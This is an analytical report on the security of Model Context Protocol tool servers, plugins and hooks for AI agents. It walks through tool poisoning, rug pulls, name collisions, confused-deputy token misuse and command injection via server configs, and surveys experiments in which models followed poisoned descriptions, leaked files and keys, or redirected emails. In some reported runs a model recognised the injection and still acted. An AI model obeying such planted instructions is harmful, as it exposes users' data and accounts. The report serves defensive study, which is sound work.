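# Governing third-party tool servers, plugins and guards for AI agents

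## How a third-party tool server gets its power over an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works inside an application, called the host, with access to tools. The host might be a chat client such as Claude Desktop or a coding assistant inside an editor such as Visual Studio Code. The model by itself only reads and writes text. To use a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format, naming the tool and the values to pass to it. The host runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request or its answer. What the agent can do beyond writing text depends on the tools that its host connects, and many of those come from companies and individuals with no tie to the host's maker.

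Third-party tool servers usually connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The project's introduction compares MCP to a USB-C port because the same standard connects to calendars, databases, search engines and design programs. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data through this protocol. Despite the name, it may well run on the user's own laptop. An MCP client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients.

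### History and adoption

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explained that every new data source had until then needed its own custom connection. The software developer Simon Willison's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), published the same day, described the first working version, in which Claude Desktop started servers as processes on the user's machine. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced the protocol's move to a fund under the Linux Foundation, co-founded by Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. At that time the project counted 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries used to build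 clients and servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The fifth version of the specification followed on 28 July 2026, when the project put downloads of its main SDKs at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gave a lower figure of over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year, and counted more than 950 servers in Claude's own directory. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. They show fast growth, but not how many people have connected a server or how many servers are worth connecting.

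### A configuration entry, line by line

A host reads its list of servers from a settings file called the server configuration. The entry below, for Claude Desktop on Windows, connects the filesystem server, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project publishes and whose tools read, create, move and search files. The MCP guide to local servers explains a similar entry.

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
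    "filesystem": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": [
        "-y",
        "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
        "C:\\Users\\ana\\Practice"
      ],
      "env": {
        "APPDATA": "C:\\Users\\ana\\AppData\\Roaming\\"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

- `"filesystem"` is a label for the host's menus. It gives the provider no power, and it proves nothing about who the provider is, since the person who writes the file can put any name here.
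- `"command": "npx"` names the program that the host will start. The npx tool comes with Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, and it fetches a package of code and runs it. With this line the provider's code gets to run on Ana's computer.
- `"-y"` confirms the installation in advance, so that no prompt appears.
- The package name settles whose code runs. It carries no version number here, so the publisher decides what a fresh installation contains.
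- `"C:\\Users\\ana\\Practice"` is the folder to which the server should keep. The server's own code applies this limit. The unofficial documentation site modelcontextprotocol.info's *Connect to local MCP servers* warns that a path list of this sort is an agreement with the software and no operating-system sandbox. The official guide adds that the server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can do to files whatever the user could do by hand. A dishonest package in the same position could simply ignore the line.
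- `"env"` hands the new process some environment variables, which are named values that it can read. This one holds the location of a Windows settings folder, a fix that the guide suggests when a server fails to load. Other servers expect a password or an access key for an online account in the same place, and the provider's code can then do anything that the key permits.

### From the entry to a tool call

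Suppose Ana restarts Claude Desktop and asks which work documents are in her practice folder. By the time she types the question, the host has read the file, started the server and created a client for it. The provider's code is therefore running before the model selects a tool, and it would run even if the model never called one.

The client may next send a `server/discover` message to find out which protocol versions and features the server supports. It then asks for the server's tools with a `tools/list` message. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, each tool in the reply has a name, a description of what it does, and a schema that formally states the values it accepts, all supplied by the provider. The provider may also add annotations, which are short notes on the tool's behaviour, and hosts must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server.

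According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host then merges the tools of all its servers into one list and gives that list to the model. Some hosts load the tools gradually. Either way, the tool descriptions end up in the model's context, the text it works from, alongside Ana's question and the host's own instructions. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The host then has to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix.

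The model now chooses a tool. The specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning the model may choose and call one based on its own reading of the conversation. The model writes the name of the file-search tool and the folder to search, and the host intercepts this request. Ana may then see a prompt asking for her approval. The guide to local servers says Claude Desktop will ask for approval before every file operation, but the protocol does not guarantee this. The specification says there should always be a person able to refuse a call, but it leaves the form of the interaction to each host. Because "should" marks a recommendation, a host that asks once, or never, can still comply with the protocol.

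If the call goes ahead, the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` message. The server does the work and replies with text, images or structured data. The host adds the reply to the context and the model continues. A server can also request more input, such as a missing value or Ana's confirmation. The host then collects the input and repeats the call with it attached.

One of the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The host keeps the history and passes on only what a server needs. This limits what a server receives directly, but it does less to limit the server's influence. The server still gets whatever the model writes into a call. Although each server has a separate connection, its descriptions and results enter the same context as those of the other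 servers, and the model reading them can call every server's tools.

A server may also change its tool list over time, and may show different tools to callers with different credentials, so a reviewer and an employee may see different lists. Hosts can subscribe to notices of changes, but delivery is not guaranteed, and the documentation advises hosts to keep checking the list themselves.

Until July 2026, a client had to open a session before calling a server over the web, and each later message carried the session's identifier. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog compares the old and new forms of a call. Each request now stands alone and states its own protocol version and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a server has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it returns an identifier, which the model copies into the next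 call. In *MCP Is Growing Up*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Angie Jones (2026) welcomes the change because the model can see and reason about this identifier, and the client and server can log it as part of the work. She cautions that an identifier with unlimited power would just move the risk to another layer.

### Local and remote servers

Ana's server is local. Local servers normally use the stdio transport, in which the host starts the server as a process on the same machine and the two exchange messages through the server's standard input and output. The client and the server may then run with equal privileges. The security policy of the Model Context Protocol project lists attacks between them as intended behaviour, not as vulnerabilities. This is reasonable because the user has already started the server as a program, and the message format cannot take back the rights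 that the operating system gave it.

A remote server runs on the provider's computers, and its configuration entry holds an address instead of a command like Ana's. The transport page of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes each message to such a server as an ordinary web request (an HTTP POST) to a single address. Sentry, an error-tracking company, offers its official MCP server this way. One remote server typically handles many clients. The provider's code never runs on the user's machine and cannot open files there. The server receives the values the model sends and, if the service requires a login, a token or key that gives access to some part of the user's account.

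So a remote server is safer for the laptop. Whether it is safer overall is less clear to me than the usual advice suggests, because that depends on where the valuable things are. A company that keeps all its records in online services may lose more through a broad access token than through one infected machine.

Remote servers are also harder to review, because the provider can change the code at any time. In an August 2026 guide, Benjamin Kapner of the software company Red Hat points out that what a remote server returns can change without a new commit, a review or an automated test in the repository that refers to it.

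### Plugins, skills and hooks

An extension is any third-party addition to an agent, and a tool server is one kind. Kapner's guide covers the other kinds in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

A skill is a folder of instructions for some kind of task, sometimes with scripts. The host places the skill's main file, which is ordinary prose, in the model's context as part of its instructions. The prose has an effect when the model follows it and uses tools the host already provides, but it runs nothing by itself.

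A hook is code that the host runs at a fixed moment, such as before or after a tool call, without the model choosing to run it. In Claude Code, a session-start hook is a shell command that runs at the beginning of every session, before the user has typed anything. An administrator who removes a risky tool from the model's list therefore leaves any hooks in place.

A plugin is a package that can combine servers, skills, hooks, scripts, and ready-made prompts that the user can run as commands. According to Kapner, every component of a Claude Code plugin inherits the user's full permissions and none runs in a sandbox. A skill can also invoke a command that runs a script that contacts a server, even though the user agreed only to a single installation.

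Guards use some of the same mechanisms for protection. A guard is software that inspects an agent's inputs or actions and can allow, change or block them. It may run as a hook before each tool call or in a gateway, which is a service between the agent and its servers. A guard written by a third party is also a third-party extension.

People find extensions through a registry, a catalogue that maps names to packages or addresses. A registry that users install from directly is called a marketplace. The official Model Context Protocol Registry, still in preview, is backed by Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft. It stores metadata about public servers and uses the domain name system to check who may publish under a given name.

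### The parties on whom the user relies

The first party with power over the agent is the tool provider, which writes the tool's code, descriptions and results and can change all three. Relying on a provider also means relying on everyone who could publish in its name, including someone who has stolen a maintainer's password.

A registry vets servers less than many users probably assume. Its name check ties an entry to the holder of a domain, which helps against impostors, but a domain holder can still publish bad code. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, the official registry removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, so a listing there is not an endorsement.

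The maker of the host has much more responsibility. The architecture page leaves it to the host to enforce security policy, obtain consent and keep servers apart, so a carelessly built host undoes the protocol's design even if the servers are trustworthy. For example, Anthropic's *Getting Started with Local MCP Servers on Claude Desktop* (2026) describes packages that install a local server with a single click. The user doesn't have to edit the settings file, and so may never see the command inside it. A proposal to amend the Model Context Protocol specification warned that hosts with one-click installation could run such a command without any review or consent.

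The model has to use a provider's description to learn about a tool without obeying whatever else the provider may have written there. The message format doesn't separate the two, because both arrive as text in the same field.

In an organisation, an administrator often decides whether to connect a server before the user does. Anthropic's July announcement describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a server once, after which employees get access through their existing groups and find it connected when they first log in. Employees then don't each have to judge servers on their own, but one mistaken approval affects everyone in the group.

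That leaves the user, who chooses folders, supplies keys and answers the prompts. Kapner says, without giving figures, that most developers install plugins without reading any of the source code. Even a careful user has limited information when approving a call. Ana's prompt can show her the name of the file-search tool and the folder it will search, but not what the server's code will do with the call.

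## What analysis of the protocol shows

A reader of the MCP specification can work out several attacks without running any software. For each thing a tool provider controls, such as a description or a reply, the reader asks what a dishonest provider could do with it under the rules. This shows which attacks are possible but not how often they happen, because the specification contains no data on how providers behave.

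### Five classes of attack

Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the model in a tool's description or other metadata. The design is open to this because it assumes that a description will only describe the tool. Suppose Ana, who already runs the filesystem server, adds a weather server. The description of its forecast tool includes an instruction for the model to attach the text of a work document to each request. This instruction is in the model's context before Ana asks about the weather. Only an experiment can show whether the model follows it.

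Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of MCP threats, that a tool's description is free text, which the protocol does not check and most monitoring systems do not show. The schema has the same weakness because its entries can carry their own descriptions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists tampering with the schema's structure as a separate threat. A hidden parameter or malicious default value then affects every later call, while the tool still looks compatible with the old version. An administrator who reads only the main descriptions will miss the change.

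A poisoned tool description can affect how a model uses another server's tools. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a client that also had a trusted third-party server for WhatsApp. The malicious server's descriptions steered the client into exposing message data through the trusted server, without notifying the user or asking for approval. The model reads all the servers' descriptions in the same context, so separate connections do not keep the servers apart as assumed. The risk of a server therefore depends on what else the host connects, and a reviewer who judges servers one at a time cannot see it. Some researchers call this a shadowing attack, but Shen and colleagues note that the literature uses that term and "name collision" inconsistently. The Coalition for Secure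 AI uses the similar term "shadow MCP server" for a server that runs inside an organisation without permission.

In a name collision, two tools have the same or nearly the same name, and the call goes to the wrong one. The NSA describes a related problem: some MCP software looks up a tool's name in public registries or local modules and loads whatever code it finds, so an attacker can get code to run by publishing it under a matching name. The Coalition for Secure AI also describes look-alike names, which may fool a person, and names that a model gets wrong. All these cases involve relying on a name to identify the provider. The host can separate identical names with a prefix, but that helps little against a server whose whole name imitates another's.

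A rug pull is a change that turns an extension harmful after someone has approved it. The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration also did this, showing a harmless description at installation and switching to a malicious one after its second use. The user had approved only the original description, but the host treated that approval as covering later changes. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different*, a post on his own site, distinguishes remote servers, whose operators can change descriptions at will, from local ones, which need a package update that the user installs. The update gives the user a chance to inspect the change, though Schneider thinks few do. The distinction is useful, but a local server can also change its descriptions without an update, because its program produces the tool list when the client asks for it. The package can contain the switch from the first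 day, set to trigger on a date or after a number of uses. Fixing the package version would not prevent that, although someone who read the code might find it.

The confused deputy is an old problem in computer security, in which an attacker gets a program to use authority it was given for another purpose. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes a version involving a proxy server that sits between many clients and an outside service, and uses one fixed identity with that service. When a user, Ana, first approves the proxy, the service stores a cookie in her browser to record her consent. If the proxy lets new clients register themselves, an attacker can register one and get Ana to open a link. The service recognises the proxy and the cookie, treats her earlier consent as covering every client behind the proxy, and skips the consent page. The attacker's client then receives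 a code that it can exchange for access to her account.

A server that mishandles tokens can create the same problem. A token normally names its audience, the service that should accept it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices*, a server that does not check the audience may accept a token issued for another service, and if it forwards the token unchanged, the next service may act on it. Schneider adds that a tool request does not inherently identify the user behind it. This matters most when a server uses one powerful key of its own for every request. A server that requires individual logins can at least distinguish between its users.

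### What the threat catalogues count

The Coalition for Secure AI reports almost forty threats in twelve categories, although the three tiers it sorts them into add up to 34. Seven threats, labelled "MCP specific", arise from MCP's own design, among them tool poisoning and name confusion. Eight are known problems that take a different form in MCP, such as the confused deputy. The remaining 19 are conventional threats, such as stolen tokens and command injection, that also apply to many ordinary web services. Even the "MCP specific" tier is not unique to MCP, because any protocol that gave a model descriptions written by third parties would be open to tool poisoning.

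Shen and colleagues derived 38 threat categories in four steps. They listed what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at four places: the user's prompts, the client, the message layer and the server. They compared the results with existing security frameworks and earlier work on MCP, including a taxonomy by Hou and colleagues in which malicious users are one type of attacker. Then they dropped every threat for which they found no documented case, and grouped the rest by the kind of remedy each needs. This grouping gives a rug pull a single entry, whereas the OWASP list of risks for AI agents, a widely used reference, spreads it over several.

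Dropping undocumented threats keeps out pure speculation. But a laboratory demonstration is enough to keep a threat in, so an attack that worked once in a test and one that happens every week would each get one entry. An organisation cannot tell from either catalogue which threat to worry about first.

### The NSA's analysis

The NSA published its analysis in May 2026, when the November 2025 specification was current. The NSA's main criticism is that the protocol leaves security to the people who build with it.

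The protocol made authorization optional and left it to implementers to link a session to an identity. The NSA says that many implementations leave out authentication altogether. Those that require a login often do not enforce roles, so a person who only needs to read records may also be able to change or delete them. The protocol gave client and server no way to exchange role permissions when they connected, so an administrator who wanted a read-only connection had to set it up elsewhere, for example in the account behind the access key.

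The NSA's point about approvals applies to rug pulls. Many hosts ask the user to approve access to an account and then to approve particular actions. But once the server is connected, it can often gain a capability or reach new data without further approval. Users aren't told about the change, whether it is malicious or a routine improvement. According to the specification of the time, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

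The specification also gave only basic guidance on logging and left the rest to implementers. According to the NSA, many of them record minimal operational data or none. This makes the other weaknesses harder to investigate. After a suspected rug pull, for example, an investigator would want to know which tool description the model had received when it made a call, but a log of tool names and times does not contain that information.

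MCP also relied on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, and its core specification did not require that the tokens expire or be revocable.

HTTP, the protocol of the web, also leaves user roles and audit logs to applications. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the best reason for asking more of MCP when it says that existing security frameworks assume components follow predefined logic, while in MCP a language model makes security-critical decisions based on text. A missing role check matters more when text from a stranger can influence the caller. The NSA uses "many" and "often" without giving counts, so its analysis shows what implementers may leave out but only suggests how many of them do.

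### One grant for private and public repositories

GitHub hosts code in public and private repositories. In the NSA's example, a user connects the GitHub MCP server and gives it blanket access to act on the user's behalf. The server's tools may then be able to read and write in all of the user's repositories, including private ones.

Suppose the user asks the agent to look at something in a public repository. In Shen and colleagues' account, an attacker has placed a malicious file there. The agent reads the file with one tool, and its text leads the agent to call a second tool that takes data from private repositories. In the NSA's account, a malicious or compromised tool reads the private content and then writes it into a public repository.

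Each of these calls passes GitHub's permission check, because the user may read the private repository and write to the public one, and the server is acting for the user. No check covers the movement of data from the private repository to the public one. This is a confused deputy problem in the broad sense, since the user gave the server authority for a task in the public repository and the attacker uses it to read the private one.

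The two accounts differ on the remedy. Vetting the server would help if the tool were malicious, but not if a legitimate server fetched a stranger's malicious file. A grant that covered only the public repository would stop both attacks, because the attempt to read private code would fail. This is less convenient, because a user who also wants help with private code has to set up a second grant and keep the two separate.

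Attackers may not have actually taken anyone's data this way. Shen and colleagues say attackers did this in early 2025. The NSA cites a write-up by the security firm Invariant Labs and lists the example among risks "identified and/or exploited in the real world", which could describe a demonstration.

### The dispute over local commands

On 15 April 2026 the security company OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a report on what it called a critical flaw in how hosts start local servers from a configuration entry. The official software development kits pass a command and its arguments to the operating system. If the command starts a server, the kit connects to it. Otherwise the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run. The researchers first found this behaviour in GPT Researcher, a research tool, and traced it through a library by the company LangChain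 to the official code, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*.

OX Security counted over 150 million downloads and more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and estimated up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download figure measures how widely people use the code, not how many machines let an outsider reach the setting that holds the command.

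Anthropic declined to change the design. ITPro quotes its reply that the behaviour is not a valid vulnerability because the user has to permit the change to the configuration file. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by an author who promotes his own security product, quotes another reply from Anthropic that "this design does represent a secure default". According to the same post, LangChain answered that checking untrusted input is the application developer's job, and the makers of the Cursor editor pointed out that users must click to accept a change. After OX Security's report, Anthropic did update its security policy to advise caution with adapters of this kind.

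Who is right depends on who controls the configuration. When Ana writes the entry herself, Anthropic's position is sound. She could have typed the same command in a terminal, so the kit gives nobody new power. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* treats local servers in general the same way. Running the command even when no server appears is also less serious than it sounds, because a host can hardly tell whether a program supports MCP without starting it, and a malicious program could answer the host correctly and still do damage.

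On a hosted service, a stranger may supply the configuration, and the machine belongs to someone else. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes two such cases. Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered users only remote connections in its interface, but its servers also accepted local ones. The researchers altered an outgoing request and ran a command on the company's production machines. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, was designed for local use, but the researchers found 915 copies open to the internet. It gave any visitor a session token without requiring a login. Anthropic's argument that the user gives permission fails here, because the only user who agrees to the command is the attacker. The argument that application developers should check their input still stands, though OX Security replies that the kits do nothing to warn those developers.

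The third setting is a coding assistant that can edit its own configuration file. OX Security reports that in the Windsurf editor, text from a malicious website could lead the agent to add a server entry, and the new command then ran without the user seeing the change. The company calls this "zero-click", although its own account begins with the victim visiting the site and copying a prompt from it. It lists Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI as vulnerable too, but says that Windsurf was the only one where the attack needed no user interaction. So Anthropic's defence holds up as well as the host's prompt does. If the prompt shows the full command to someone who understands it, the user has a real choice. (A publisher in a marketplace can also supply the command, which is a question of what marketplaces check.)

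OX Security proposed several remedies, including a list of permitted programs in the official kits and a flag that developers would have to set before running arbitrary commands. But OX Security itself found a way around such a list in Flowise, a tool for building agents. Flowise already permitted only certain programs and removed special characters, and the researchers got past this in one step because a permitted program, npx, can run other commands. Ana's ordinary entry also starts with npx, so a list of program names in the official kits would either have the same weakness or block many legitimate servers. OX Security also suggested that developers fix the complete commands in advance and let users only choose among them, which avoids this problem. OX Security has the stronger argument on the flag. It would stop no attack by itself, but it would take little effort, and developers would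 see from it that the function is dangerous.

The report identifies a hazard for anyone who builds a service on these kits, but it does not show that outsiders can run commands on every machine that uses MCP. Application makers can also fix their own code, and OX Security marks three of the ten affected products on its list as patched.

### What the July 2026 specification closes

The biggest security improvements in the July 2026 specification are in how clients log in to remote servers. An authorization server checks a login and issues tokens, and a client connected to several providers may use several authorization servers. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* requires a client to store its credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and never to use them with another. If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, the client must register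 again. If the client follows these rules, a malicious MCP server can no longer name its own authorization server to collect credentials issued by another.

The Agentic AI Foundation explains that when an authorization server's reply includes the issuer's name, the client must now also verify that name to check who is answering. Authorization servers "should" include the name but don't have to, and without it the client can't make this check.

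The risk of a confused deputy attack has fallen somewhat, because automatic client registration, which the proxy attack uses, is now deprecated in favour of another method. It still works with authorization servers that lack the replacement, and the project's policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months. Removing sessions also removes the session identifiers that the NSA feared an attacker might steal, but a stolen bearer token is as useful as before.

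In May the NSA objected that MCP let servers send requests to clients, reversing the usual pattern. A server can now ask for input only in its reply to a call. When a server asks for confirmation of a risky action, this guards against a model's mistakes but not against a dishonest server, because the server decides whether to ask.

The change will give investigators better records where someone keeps them, but it doesn't require anyone to do so. The protocol's own logging feature is deprecated in favor of ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. The Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) describes standard labels that let one trace follow a call from the host through the server to the systems behind it. Each web request must also name the tool in its header, and servers reject a request whose header and body don't match, so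 a gateway can record the tool's name without reading the message body.

Several weaknesses remain. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is still optional, and local servers should not use the scheme. The list of key changes includes nothing on role permissions, local commands, or asking the user again when a tool's description changes. The scope of the project's security group includes server identity, meaning proof that a server is what it claims to be before a client sends it work. Such proof would help against impostors but would not prevent a rug pull by the genuine provider, whose identity has not changed.

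Clients and servers also have to adopt the new version before any of this takes effect. Anthropic said on the day the version was released that support was still rolling out across Claude's products.

### Cached tool lists and changed descriptions

A host can notice a changed tool description only if it fetches the tool list again. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to specify how long a client may treat a list as fresh. If a server specifies five minutes, the client can use its stored copy for that long and should fetch a new one the next time it needs the list after that. The server may change the list before the five minutes are up. A change notice makes the stored copy stale at once, but servers need not offer notices. Under the Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, a server that offers them "should" send them but is not required to.

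Caching delays both the detection of a newly poisoned description and the harm it does, because the model keeps reading the old description while the client uses its stored copy. The danger is greater when a reviewer inspects a stored copy while other clients fetch the new list. A server can also mark its list as public, which allows a gateway to store one copy and serve it to every user, so one fetch at the wrong moment could spread a poisoned description through a whole company. The provider chooses how long the list stays fresh and whether it is public, so these settings do not protect against the provider. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python kit marks every list as private and immediately stale by default, and a cautious client can ignore a longer freshness period.

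Fetching the list more often does not solve the problem, because the latest descriptions may not have been approved. To check, the host has to keep the approved text and compare it with the new list. Under the July specification, servers should now return their tools in a consistent order, so a difference between two lists is more likely to be a real change. But a long list may arrive in several pages, and if the provider alters it between pages, the client can end up with duplicates or gaps. To get a reliable record, the host needs to fetch the whole list again from the beginning. Even then, the comparison covers only what the server advertises, and a provider can change what the code does with a call without changing any description.

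## What controlled experiments show about malicious servers

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs connected agents to hostile servers it had written. The terms "tool poisoning" and "MCP rug pull" come from these demonstrations. The company's *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two tests on the Cursor editor. In one, the hostile server offered a tool that added two numbers. The tool also had an extra text parameter, and the tool's description contained instructions for the model to fill it with the contents of private files. Cursor's agent read the user's server configuration, which often contains credentials, and the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. It sent both to the server along with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but even the expanded view of the approval prompt did not show the full call.

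In the other test, the adding tool's description contained a false rule about the email tool of a second, trusted server. The agent then addressed every email to the attacker, even though the user had named someone else. The attack did not require the agent to call the adding tool.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days later, is the original account of the WhatsApp rug pull that the NSA describes, in which the tool description became malicious the second time the server launched. Cursor asked for approval before sending the message that carried the chat history to the attacker, so the user could still have stopped the theft. But the prompt showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The user had to scroll right to see the stolen messages, and Cursor's window gave little sign that the text continued.

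Invariant Labs also got an agent to leak WhatsApp contacts without a hostile server, by sending the user a message that contained instructions. This took more work, because the message had to imitate the format of a tool result. The company suggested that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how often they succeed, because Invariant Labs didn't report how many attempts it made. The company was also advertising a product against such attacks on the same pages.

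### MCPTox and the models of 2025

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tried to measure the rate. They collected 353 genuine tools from 45 real servers and, with help from language models, wrote 1,348 poisoned test cases, which they checked by hand. In each case the model received the genuine tools, one poisoned tool description and an ordinary user request, and the researchers looked at which tool call it wrote. They tested 20 model settings, counting some models twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

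An attack succeeded if the model called a genuine tool to do what the poisoned description asked. A call to the poisoned tool itself counted as a failed attack, because it would be easier to notice. The researchers excluded invalid outputs from the calculation. The score therefore measures what the model tried to do, not whether a host would have stopped it or whether any data would have reached an attacker.

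On average, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the middle at 34.3%, and Qwen3-14b without reasoning had the lowest rate at 5.1%. These are all older models, so the figures are not a sound basis for choosing a model today.

The models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Attacks usually failed because the model ignored the instruction, and in 18.9% of the failures it called the poisoned tool directly. A low score in MCPTox is therefore weak evidence that a model recognised an attack.

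The most successful attacks, which worked 46.7% of the time, changed one value in a call that the user wanted anyway, such as the recipient of an email. Attacks that made the model call a different tool from the one the user needed worked 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool and 26.7% when that tool was presented as a background check. Approval prompts are a weak defense against changed values, because a user who asked to send an email expects a prompt about sending one and may not notice that the recipient is wrong.

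Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. Their best evidence is the effect of reasoning, which raised the share of attacks that Qwen3-8b followed from 14.0% to 41.8% and also raised it for the three larger Qwen3 models. The evidence on model size is less consistent. With reasoning on, the 14b model followed fewer attacks than the 8b model, and the largest model followed fewer than the 32b model.

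*When the Manual Lies* (2026) also tested models of that period and found that the five most capable ones carried out the malicious instruction in over 89% of cases. Some smaller models failed to do so because they could not complete an attack with several steps. A model that is safe for this reason may become unsafe when its maker improves it.

### Newer models

In the newest replication, run on 22–24 July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026). They ran each model through 11 frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and also directly through OpenAI's programming interface. Each agent had a trusted server with file and web tools, a hostile server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's machine and recorded whatever reached it. Unlike in MCPTox, the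 tools actually ran.

The overall success rate was 22.9%, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Some current models recognise these attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 runs, citing the poisoned description. But in four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

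The claim that more capable models are more vulnerable no longer holds in general. Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each company invests in safety training. They add that the attacks came from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar ones in training. Those models might be more vulnerable to a new attack.

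The fall from 36.5% to 22.9% is not good evidence of a year's progress, because the two studies used different attacks, surrounding software and definitions of success. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox but 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not check whether each model could complete the tasks without an attack, so a model that rarely managed to use the tools would look resistant. Comparisons within one study are safer, and the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 is a real sign of improvement.

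Better models help mainly against attacks that depend on persuasive wording. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models on WebMCP, a related system through which websites offer tools to agents. From the older models to the newer ones, the average success rate of one attack that relied on a tool's description fell from 35% to 17%, but the rate for another stayed at 36%. Two attacks that relied only on the tool's presence still worked 94% and 100% of the time.

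### What the host contributes

Shaikh and Montaruli found that attacks succeeded at almost the same rate, between 23.4% and 26.1%, in nine of their twelve configurations. They read the frameworks' code and found that none of them checks tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Two configurations had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI doesn't allow two tools to be registered under the same name, which blocked 14 of the scenarios and reduced its rate to 16.6%. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call that the attacker wanted.

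The researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP development kit answered that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain said its library was supposed to pass on descriptions unchanged. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Each answer is defensible for one piece of software, but a company that builds an agent from these parts gets no check unless it adds one.

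*Weighing the Envelope* (2026), a paper on defences around a single agent, cites another study in which the framework, meaning the software around the model, explained only 0.5% of the variance. This suggests that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of host, although a framework is only part of a host. A finished application such as Cursor also adds its own system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model) and approval screens.

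In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that these additions can determine whether an attack succeeds. They tested hostile servers on Claude Desktop, Cursor and a simple host built with the open-source fast-agent framework. With GPT-4o, a poisoned description worked in all 15 attempts in the fast-agent host and in none in Cursor. When the researchers gave the fast-agent host Cursor's system prompt, the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%. The averages in the July 2026 study can hide effects like this. For Llama 4 Maverick alone, the success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar configurations.

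A system prompt that works well for one model may not suit another. *Weighing the Envelope* cites an experiment in which the same prompt-based defence helped some models and hurt others.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the broadest comparison of finished hosts in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. In November 2025 they tested four poisoned tools on seven hosts, which they call clients. The first tool used a hidden parameter to request private files, as in Invariant Labs' first test. The second claimed top priority so that it could log the use of all other tools. The third instructed the model to show a link that concealed its destination, and the fourth instructed it to download and run a script.

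| Host and model | Private files | Logging | Concealed link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
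| Langflow, Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor, several models | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

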